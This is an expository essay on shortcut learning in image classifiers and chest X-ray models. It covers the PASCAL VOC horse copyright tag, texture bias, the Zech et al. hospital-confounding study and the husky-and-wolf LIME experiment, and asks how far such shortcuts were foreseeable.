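Most of these researchers identified a cue by studying an existing dataset. Their findings let anyone still using that dataset predict a specific shortcut a model might learn. People building a new dataset could predict only the kind of problem to expect, but in more detail than the statisticians' warnings allowed, because the findings showed that misleading cues can come from backgrounds, photographers' habits, message headers, and workers who write sentences in a hurry. Only a few researchers named a cue, such as the water around boats, without first measuring it.

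The warnings are poor evidence of how common shortcuts were. Researchers usually examined datasets they already suspected, and they had little reason to publish a search that found nothing. Sturm's survey counted how researchers tested their systems but did not measure how many of those systems relied on shortcuts.

Each field mostly published for its own members. Vision conferences covered backgrounds and dataset bias, and music research conferences covered "horses". The papers on leakage, asthma and newsgroups all appeared at KDD, the main data-mining conference, between 2011 and 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues cited the work on leakage, so ideas did spread within that community. A researcher training networks on medical images could have missed all of this without being careless, although a search for "dataset bias" would have found the vision papers.

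The evidence about neural networks came later than the rest. The vision studies of 2006 and 2011 used support vector machines and hand-designed features, so their findings might not have applied to neural networks, which learn their own features. The pneumonia researchers had already feared that neural networks learned shortcuts too, but had not measured it. By 2016 Sturm had measured a deep network's reliance on tempo, and by 2018 other researchers had found that leading networks for language tasks and for answering questions about pictures did worse without the easy cues.

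## How far the particular shortcut could be predicted

By 2018 a well-read developer had good reason to expect that a neural network would learn some shortcut. Predicting which cue it would use was harder, and the difficulty varied by case. Anyone who thinks about where cows live can guess that grass might mislead a model meant to identify cows. Other cues could be found only by going through the pictures one by one, and people cannot see some cues at all.

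### Cows on the beach

The example of a model failing to recognize a cow on a beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), where it is an illustration rather than a measurement. The researchers gave three photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled the one in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two photographs taken by the water.

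The researchers used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal triggers them. The scenery at each site hardly changes, and each site has its own mix of species, so the scenery is a clue to the animal. The researchers trained neural networks on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested the networks on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites in the same region.

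| What the network received | Errors at known sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only a box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

This failure took no special insight to predict, since Ponce and colleagues had warned about cars in fields twelve years earlier. But someone who predicted "the background" would have been only partly right. Even when the images were cropped to remove most of the scenery, the error rate more than doubled at new sites. The little background left in the crops may have contributed, as may differences between sites in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

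### A tag in the corner

Torralba and Efros's remark about boats and water is a fair test of whether a particular shortcut could be predicted, because they published it in 2011 without checking it. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues examined two programs that recognise the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a standard picture collection. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small patches of a picture as a long list of numbers and passes the list to a support vector machine.

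To find out which pixels mattered, they used an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, the relevance of unit $i$ is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

The process ends at the pixels, whose relevance adds up to the original score and can be drawn as a heatmap.

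To recognize boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the water. The average pixel outside the box around the boat had 1.08 times as much relevance as the average pixel inside it. For the deep network the ratio was 0.28, and the heatmaps highlighted the boat itself. Torralba and Efros had named water as a cue four years before anyone found a model using it, but of these two models, only the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on it.

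Nobody seems to have predicted that the same classifier would use a copyright tag to recognise horses. Its average precision on horses was 80.5%, almost as high as the deep network's 81.6%. But its heatmaps were brightest in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small copyright tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer barely changed. The average heatmap over many horse pictures was bright in the same corner, so the effect was not limited to one photograph.

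*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) added the reverse test, in which pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The tag and the removal test had already appeared in the preprint of *Analyzing Classifiers*, dated 1 December 2015. The pictures come from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, so by then researchers had used them for about eight years without reporting the tag.

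People could have predicted the tag by inspecting the data, but not by reasoning about horses. One horse picture in five had the tag, so someone who looked at ten of them at random had an 89% chance of seeing it at least once ($1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$). That person would still have had to notice that pictures of other objects lacked the tag, and people rarely go through all of a collection this large (9,963 pictures).

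### A cue that was not in the photographs

The 2016 paper concluded that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its surroundings. Aeroplanes looked like the clearest case, because the deep network's ratio of relevance outside the object to relevance inside it was 0.09, the lowest of all 20 classes.

Three years later, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a method that sorts a model's heatmaps into groups of similar ones, so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. One group of aeroplane heatmaps was bright along the edges. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have sky at the edge, so the padding was a smooth blue strip, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers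 changed the padding method, the network's answers changed considerably.

This was apparently the same network the team had praised in 2016, because the two papers report identical scores for every class. The team had checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the network's use of the padding. The low average ratio had not revealed it either, perhaps because the network used the padding for only some of the pictures.

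A careful person might have guessed that a model would associate aeroplanes with blue sky. But nobody could have found the strips by inspecting the original photographs, because the team's own software added them afterwards. Even specialists in finding shortcuts, with an attribution method to help them, overlooked the strips for years.

### When experts expected the opposite

The reliance on texture was harder to predict, because the usual view of deep networks would have misled a forecaster. Many researchers believed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts, and parts into the shape of a whole object. The 2016 heatmap study fits this view, since it attributed the deep network's success with sheep to their outline and found that the network ignored the wool.

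Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the belief with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these and showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. The table covers only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
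|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In 2015 Gatys and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only a network's summary of texture did almost as well as the network itself. In 2016 Ballester and de Araújo found that networks were bad at recognising sketches, which have shape but no texture. Someone who put these results together could have suspected that networks relied on texture two years before the experiment. But other studies from the same years, including one that compared networks to children, reported that networks recognise shape much as people do.

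In their 2020 overview, Geirhos and colleagues blame how easily we assume, without noticing, that a machine performing as well as a person works in the same way. This would explain why experts could accept the general warning about misleading cues and still expect networks to use shape.

The finding is now disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a forced choice between two conflicting cues is a poor measure of what a network normally relies on. They instead removed shape, texture or colour from pictures, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts. They also found that the preferred cue varies by field. Colour matters most in medical images, and texture matters more in aerial and satellite images. In both studies, these networks differed from people. But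 specialists still disagree about which cue the networks rely on seven years after the original finding, so we can't reasonably expect anyone to have named it beforehand.

### Patterns nobody can see

An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a network's answer completely. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations affect real patterns in the data. They said these patterns help to predict the label in ordinary pictures, but people can't make sense of them and tiny changes destroy them. Before then, many had for years regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

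For the main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered pictures imperceptibly until a trained network gave each one a wrong label they had chosen. They then filed each picture under that label, so a dog that the network now called a cat went in with the cats. To a person, the resulting collection looks full of mistakes. Yet a new network trained only on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so it must have learned about cats from something in the altered pictures that people could not see. In a second experiment, the researchers removed such patterns from the training pictures. The resulting networks were much harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

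Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use these patterns and are blind spots of one network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the patterns are closely tied to features people recognise, so they may be less alien than they look. It is also debatable whether the patterns count as shortcuts, because they still work on new photographs that nobody has tampered with. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether people would use such patterns if they could see them.

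None of this makes the patterns easier to predict. A researcher in 2010 could have said that photographs might contain useful information that people can't perceive, but couldn't have identified that information by inspecting them.

### Which cue a network prefers

Even a complete list of cues would not be enough to predict which one a network would use. Statisticians could have done the two-cue calculation in 1950, but it leaves out how easily a network can learn each cue. Research since 2020 has found that how easily a cue is learned can matter more than how reliable it is.

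Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several cues each determined the label completely, but some required a more complicated rule than others. In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. After training networks on these datasets, they scrambled either the simplest cue or all the others. Scrambling the simplest cue reduced the networks' AUC to about 0.5, which is chance, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.00. Networks of several architectures had ignored everything except the simplest cue.

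In the same year, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen found that when two cues were equally reliable, trained networks relied more on the one that had been easier to read from their internal features before training. In some cases, networks relied on the easier cue even when the harder one was more reliable.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a simple case. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label depends only on the first two:

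$$y=-x_1x_2$$

The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share $\lambda$ of cases. The remaining numbers are random noise. The model is a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples.

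According to the theorem, as $d$ grows, the trained network gets almost every example right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost every example wrong when it doesn't. This happens even when the same kind of network could learn the XOR rule from that much data if the shortcut were absent. The theorem requires a wide enough network, large batches, and suitably small initial weights and learning rate. Its most restrictive condition is that $\lambda$ be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so exceptions to the shortcut must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer.

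The proof shows why the network learns the shortcut instead of the XOR rule. The third number is correlated with the label on its own, so the first training steps strengthen the weights attached to it. Neither the first number nor the second carries any information about the label on its own, so the initial updates to the weights for the XOR rule are smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The shortcut soon gives confident, correct answers on nearly all examples. Training changes the weights mainly in response to errors, so those examples then have little further effect, and the exceptions are too rare to teach the network the XOR rule.

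The 1950 calculation would have led to the wrong prediction here. The first two numbers determine the label, so the best possible rule ignores the third number, the shortcut, which predicts the label imperfectly. The network uses the shortcut anyway because of how it learns.

In simulations with 100 inputs and a weaker shortcut, which made exceptions more common, the network eventually learned the XOR rule too and classified the exceptions correctly, although it never fully discarded the shortcut. The theorem covers only one small type of network on artificial data, so it explains a mechanism but doesn't establish how often real networks behave this way.

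A more basic limitation of this theory as a forecasting tool is that it can rank cues only after someone has listed them and measured how simple they are. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and so used partly artificial datasets in which the features were easy to identify. They supply a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. How easy a cue is to learn also depends on the model, as it did for location in the pictures of stars and moons.

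The horse tag has a plausible explanation of this sort, which Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed after finding the tag. The Fisher vector classifier divides each picture into regions and keeps separate numbers for each, so a mark that is always in the bottom left always affects the numbers for that region. The deep network did not divide pictures this way, and it had also been trained on the far larger ImageNet and a later edition of PASCAL VOC, so the two models did not have the same opportunity to learn the shortcut. Someone who knew about the tag and understood both models might have predicted which one would use it, but nobody knew about the tag.

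### Protection without a prediction

Those who call shortcuts foreseeable can accept all this and reply that nobody has to predict the particular cue. Randomised data collection and tests on data from other sources also work against unknown cues.

The camera traps are good evidence for this reply. Without knowing what the networks were relying on, Beery and colleagues found that errors doubled at new sites. They did this by keeping whole sites out of the training data, instead of dividing the pictures without regard to where they came from. This general precaution takes almost no extra work if each picture's site is on record. Yet according to their review, no earlier study on classifying camera-trap pictures had reported results for unseen sites. One of those studies had achieved 94.9% accuracy on pictures from the Serengeti.

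Randomised collection can prevent a shortcut instead of just detecting it, and would have dealt with the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. But it can't remove correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between boats and water, and biologists can't assign coyotes to camera sites at random.

External tests can't expose every cue either. Horse pictures from a collection without tags would probably have exposed at least part of the classifier's weakness. But new photographs won't expose the padding if developers put them through the same software, because the new aeroplanes get blue strips too. Texture persists too, since cats have fur wherever someone photographs them. Geirhos and colleagues had to create pictures that no camera could have taken, and they could do so only because they already suspected texture.

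Defenders of general safeguards can reasonably reply that if a cue keeps working in tests at many new sources, it will probably keep working in ordinary use, so relying on it may do little harm. That reply is less reassuring if conditions can change in ways the tests did not cover. For example, a developer who reused the aeroplane network with different padding could get different answers from the same photographs.

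Testers also have to decide which differences to test. In their 2020 overview, Geirhos and colleagues recommended making out-of-distribution tests standard, and said that a good one needs a clear difference from the training data, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models do poorly. They hoped for a simple procedure to replace the i.i.d. test but had none to offer. A developer in 2018 could have tested a model at a new site or hospital, but had no standard test that also covered padding, texture and invisible patterns.

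Repairing a model usually takes more knowledge than detecting that it fails. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the reliance on texture by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This was also randomisation, but they had to know that texture was the feature to randomise. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape in 81% of cases, up from 22%. It also handled almost every kind of distortion they tested better, although it had trained on none of them.

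Beery and colleagues had no particular shortcut to suspect. They adapted a method meant to make a network ignore differences between sites, but it did not improve performance. Eight years later, *WildIng* (2026) was still using their pictures to work on the problem of models failing in new places.

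## The chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, much as camera-trap sites differ in their scenery and animals. In 2018 researchers reported that a neural network could tell almost perfectly which hospital had taken a chest X-ray, and that networks trained to detect pneumonia scored higher by using this information. The claims, warnings and measurements all have dates, which makes the case useful for judging foresight. Anyone with the data could also have worked out part of the result by arithmetic before training a network.

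### A claim about radiologists

On 14 November 2017, a group at Stanford University posted a paper on a program called CheXNet. *CheXNet* (2017) reports that the group trained a 121-layer convolutional network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled with 14 diseases. Four radiologists labelled a test set, and the network beat their average on the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. Stanford Engineering's *Can an algorithm diagnose pneumonia better than a radiologist?* described the program as better at diagnosing pneumonia than expert radiologists working alone. Three days after the paper appeared, the head of the group, Andrew Ng, asked on Twitter, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?", according to the trade magazine Practical Patient Care.

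All the X-rays in ChestX-ray14 came from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A high score on held-out X-rays from that collection was therefore evidence of how well the network performed on NIH patients and scanners, but did not establish how well it would perform elsewhere.

### Three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. They had 158,323 X-rays: the 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rates were 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

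They trained one pneumonia network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing. They trained none of the pneumonia networks on Indiana X-rays. The scores below are AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
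| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals than on X-rays from familiar ones. The two networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but those included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop.

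The pooled network, trained on both hospitals, fell from 0.931 to 0.815. Zech and colleagues also worked out what would happen if each test used a threshold that caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. The pooled network would then wrongly flag 29% of the other patients in the combined test and 77% in Indiana. (With 39 cases, the Indiana threshold depends on the scores of one or two patients.)

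The network did no worse in Indiana than at either of its training hospitals alone. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, about the same as its 0.805 at Mount Sinai and higher than its 0.733 at NIH, and it was the best of the three networks in Indiana. The unusual score is the 0.931 on the two training hospitals together, which is much higher than its score on either one separately.

### What the hospital alone predicts

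The explanation is in how AUC works. It pairs every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't, and measures the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, counting ties as half.

Now suppose a "model" ignores the X-rays and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. The test set had 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the published rates, Mount Sinai would have about 2,869 X-rays with pneumonia and 5,519 without, and NIH about 265 with and 21,797 without. So 91.6% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and 79.8% of those without it come from NIH. The AUC is

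$$0.916\times 0.798+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.916\times 0.202+0.084\times 0.798\right)\approx 0.857.$$

The first product is the share of pairs, about 73%, in which the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. The hospital ranking orders all of these pairs correctly. The bracket covers pairs from the same hospital, which are ties. The ranking is wrong for the remaining 2%.

Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for the same ranking. The small difference is probably because pneumonia was a little more common in the Mount Sinai test set than in the hospital's whole collection. The published error rates imply a pneumonia rate of about 36% in the test set, and using that rate in the calculation gives 0.861.

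The pooled network scored 0.931 on the combined test. That is far above 0.5, the score for guessing, but only modestly above 0.861, the score for a ranking that used no information from the lungs. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the same test, so it did no better than that ranking.

This calculation needs only four counts and no neural network. The researchers had all four counts once they had labelled the X-rays and divided up the patients, but they added the calculation only "after external review", in their words. By July 2018 they had added it to their preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. The team was interested enough in confounding to put it in the title, but had not started with the simplest measure of it.

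The gap between the hospitals also came partly from how the researchers labelled the X-rays. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so a high rate of pneumonia was to be expected. But the labelling program for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Different labelling standards can lower a network's score at a new hospital even if the network uses no shortcut.

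### Changing the pneumonia rates

The calculation shows how much knowing the hospital can help predict pneumonia, but a network might not use that knowledge. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each group. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

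The "hospital alone" column applies the formula above to equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
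| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on new patients from the same two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but this improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers chose the groups to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from, and the pattern appeared whichever hospital had more cases.

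It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana, rather than only inflating their scores at the hospitals they were trained on. The Indiana scores fall steadily as the rates move apart, which suggests that it did. But the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) and for the balanced network's score (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

Retellings often omit the balanced network. With equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals, knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, yet the network still scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. It had learned something about pneumonia, or about the patients who get it, that also worked at a hospital it had not been trained on. The skewed networks scored higher than they could have by using the hospital alone (0.899 against 0.758 in the most extreme case),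 so they were probably combining the shortcut with real signs of disease.

### More than a metal marker

Radiology technicians place small metal tokens on or near the patient to mark the left or right side, and these tokens look different at different hospitals. The tokens did matter, but the popular account that the network took a shortcut by detecting them is wrong in two ways.

The heatmaps that highlighted the token came from a separate network, which the researchers had trained to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. This accuracy shows that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but the evidence that the pneumonia networks used that information comes from the experiment with different pneumonia rates.

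The token was also only one cue among many. The researchers divided each picture into 49 regions and checked which were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. In 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 regions per picture passed this test, and no picture had fewer than 21. Even if someone had guessed that the token was a cue, covering it up would have left the shortcut almost intact. Zech and colleagues suggest that the other cues may include differences in how hospitals take, process and compress the images, many of which a person would never notice.

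CheXNet could not have gained anything by recognising the hospital, since all its X-rays came from the same one, but X-rays from a single hospital can contain other shortcuts. In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, John Zech examined heatmaps for individual NIH patients. The network ranked one patient at the 97.5th percentile for pneumonia risk, a good prediction because the right lung had suspicious patches. But the heatmap showed that two of the most worrying parts of that lung had lowered the score. The lower edges of the picture had raised it most, perhaps because they revealed the type of scanner.

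Other heatmaps were bright on the word "PORTABLE", which appears on X-rays taken at the bedside of patients too ill to move. Zech picked these heatmaps as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happened, and the NIH data did not record which scans were portable. But that information was easy to get from the X-rays. Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, took a network trained to detect diseases in the same collection and found that its internal features revealed whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, with an AUC of 0.998. Front-to-back pictures are common at the bedside.

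Baltruschat and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the diseases from only the patient's age, sex and the direction of the X-ray view, without the image. Its average AUC across the diseases was 0.61, much lower than the 0.861 that the hospital alone gave in Zech's combined test.

A test at another hospital might not expose the portable-scanner shortcut, because doctors everywhere order bedside X-rays for very ill patients. As Zech points out, a network could use this cue successfully at many hospitals and still be of little help to the doctor, who already knows the patient is too ill to get out of bed.

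### Warnings before the measurement

On 16 October 2017, a month before CheXNet appeared, the mathematician and programmer Dan Piponi described almost exactly the problem that Zech's team would later measure. In a remark quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he gave an example from work in which a diagnostic network had used the annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, which helped because "hospitals specialise in different injuries".

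That sentence identifies both parts of the mechanism, the differences in patients between hospitals and the marks on the film that reveal which hospital it was. It reported a failure that had already happened, so it is better evidence than a guess. But Piponi gave no figures and did not name the dataset or the network, and few radiology researchers probably saw the remark. It shows that at least one person who worked with such networks knew about the problem in 2017, but not that the field as a whole did.

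The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner published a much more detailed warning on 18 December 2017, five weeks after CheXNet. Oakden-Rayner had looked through the images in ChestX-ray14 and found that many labels were wrong or medically unimportant. Because the test labels had the same faults as the training labels, a network could score well with predictions that made no medical sense. Oakden-Rayner also warned that medical images are full of features that separate groups of patients, and urged researchers to check what their models had learned.

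One example was the chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The lung collapses when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall, and the tube lets that air out. Many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in ChestX-ray14 showed patients who already had a drain, which is much easier to see than the collapse itself.

Zech and colleagues, who consulted the post on 26 January 2018, cite it and explain the danger in their November 2018 article. A network that had learned to rely on the tube could miss an untreated pneumothorax in an emergency department, where finding one is most urgent.

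### Measuring the chest drains

Baltruschat and colleagues looked for this effect in April 2019. They presented heatmaps for two pneumothorax patients, one bright over the collapsed part of the lung and the other bright over the drain. They concluded that their results proved Oakden-Rayner's concerns, but two heatmaps are weak evidence for that.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) published better evidence in September, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the pneumothorax cases missed by the copy of CheXNet that Zech had made public, and found that many had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, and the team scored the model separately on cases with and without them.

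| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Some of the gap may have other causes, since an untreated pneumothorax may be smaller and harder for anyone to see, and the labels for patients with drains were more reliable. We therefore can't tell from the comparison exactly how much the network relied on the drain. But the comparison does show that the network was much worse at finding untreated cases, which mattered most, and that the overall score hid this.

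Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem without specifying drains in advance. They used a standard clustering program to group the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person looking through the groups would have had a good chance of noticing them. The same program did not separate the important subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, so clustering could not replace knowing what to look for.

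For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data-science students with no experience of medical imaging learned to recognise drains from reference material, then labelled them in a different collection until they had 300 pneumothorax X-rays with drains. It is harder to realise that the drain is the treatment, so it cannot help a model detect pneumothorax in an untreated patient. Researchers still use drains to study shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training sets built so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines drains in a model that links X-rays to text.

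### How much was foreseeable?

By 2017, researchers had good reason to expect that an X-ray network might do worse at a new hospital. Doctors had known since the 1970s that a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on which patients are tested, and Torralba and Efros had shown in 2011 that a classifier could often tell which collection a photograph came from. Some medical imaging researchers were also already using external validation. Zech and colleagues cite a 2017 study that tested networks for eye disease on photographs from outside hospital systems and reported AUCs from 0.889 to 0.983.

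Radiology researchers were late to do the same. In November 2018, Zech and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had tested radiology networks on data from an outside source. They may have missed one, but they would have known if the practice had been common. This kind of failure was foreseeable, and a sensible precaution existed, but radiology researchers had rarely if ever taken it.

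The easiest version of that precaution might not have worked, though. The Stanford group could have tested CheXNet on the Indiana X-rays, which were public. But Zech's copy, trained on NIH data alone, scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer who ran only that test would probably have been reassured. The same network's score dropped clearly at Mount Sinai, to 0.695, but those X-rays were not public.

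The pooled network's shortcut was foreseeable in much more detail. Pearson's 1899 point about mixing different groups applies to it. The pneumonia rate and the number of test X-rays at each hospital were enough to calculate that identifying the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.86. Someone who also knew Piponi's example could have predicted, before training began, that this network would use the hospital and that its score on the combined test would be misleading. I would count this as foreseeable in particular, because the prediction would have been about a specific dataset and confounder, even without knowing which marks in the picture would reveal the hospital. Researchers had far less excuse when models for detecting COVID-19 later had a similar problem.

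The specific shortcut of the chest drain was also foreseeable, but only to someone who looked at the X-rays and understood how doctors treat a collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner named the dataset, the disease and the cue 21 months before the team measured the gap. Testing at a second hospital would have been a poor way to find this shortcut, since doctors elsewhere also use drains.

Other cues were visible to anyone who opened the files. Zech's team trained another network to identify which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray, and it was right for all 5,805 test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. The researchers worked out why only afterwards, when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with the colours inverted, so that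 air looked white instead of black.

Nobody could have predicted the inverted pictures by reasoning about pneumonia, but looking at one X-ray from each department would have revealed them. The inversion would also have been little use as a shortcut, because few of the pictures came from the emergency department and its pneumonia rate was 32.8%, against 41.1% on the wards. Ranking these patients by department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51.

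## The husky and wolf classifier

Looking through the data helps only if people notice a misleading cue when they see it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The classifier is now one of the best-known examples of a shortcut, and people often retell the story as though the snow had surprised the researchers.

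### Built to fail

The researchers chose 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the pictures through Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, and took the output of an early layer. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as colours and edges. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature $z_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

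$$P(\text{wolf})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i z_i)}}$$

Training adjusted only $b$ and the weights, and left the network unchanged. There were far more features than pictures, so many different sets of weights could have fitted all 20 pictures perfectly.

On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people could detect the problem.

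The classifier is therefore not evidence of how often models learn backgrounds by accident. If anything, it is a small example of foresight, because the researchers named the cue before training and the classifier then used it. But the prediction was easy, because they had left out every picture that would have contradicted the cue.

### What the students noticed

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten test pictures with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labeled a husky, and a husky in snow, which it labeled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

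The students then answered the same questions after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches that had most influenced each of the classifier's predictions. Three evaluators read the students' reasoning and decided by majority who had mentioned the snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
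| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Fewer than half of these trained students named the cue from the examples alone, and all of them also speculated about other patterns. Seventeen did not trust the classifier at that stage, so at least five distrusted it without identifying the background as a possible problem.

The ten pictures also made the task easier than usual. Snow accounts for all ten of the classifier's answers, and the kind of animal for only eight. Without the two mistakes, either would have explained every answer. The classifier would have made no such mistakes on an i.i.d. test set, whose pictures were chosen the same way as the training set. But a developer could have looked at the training pictures, where the snow behind every wolf is hard to miss.

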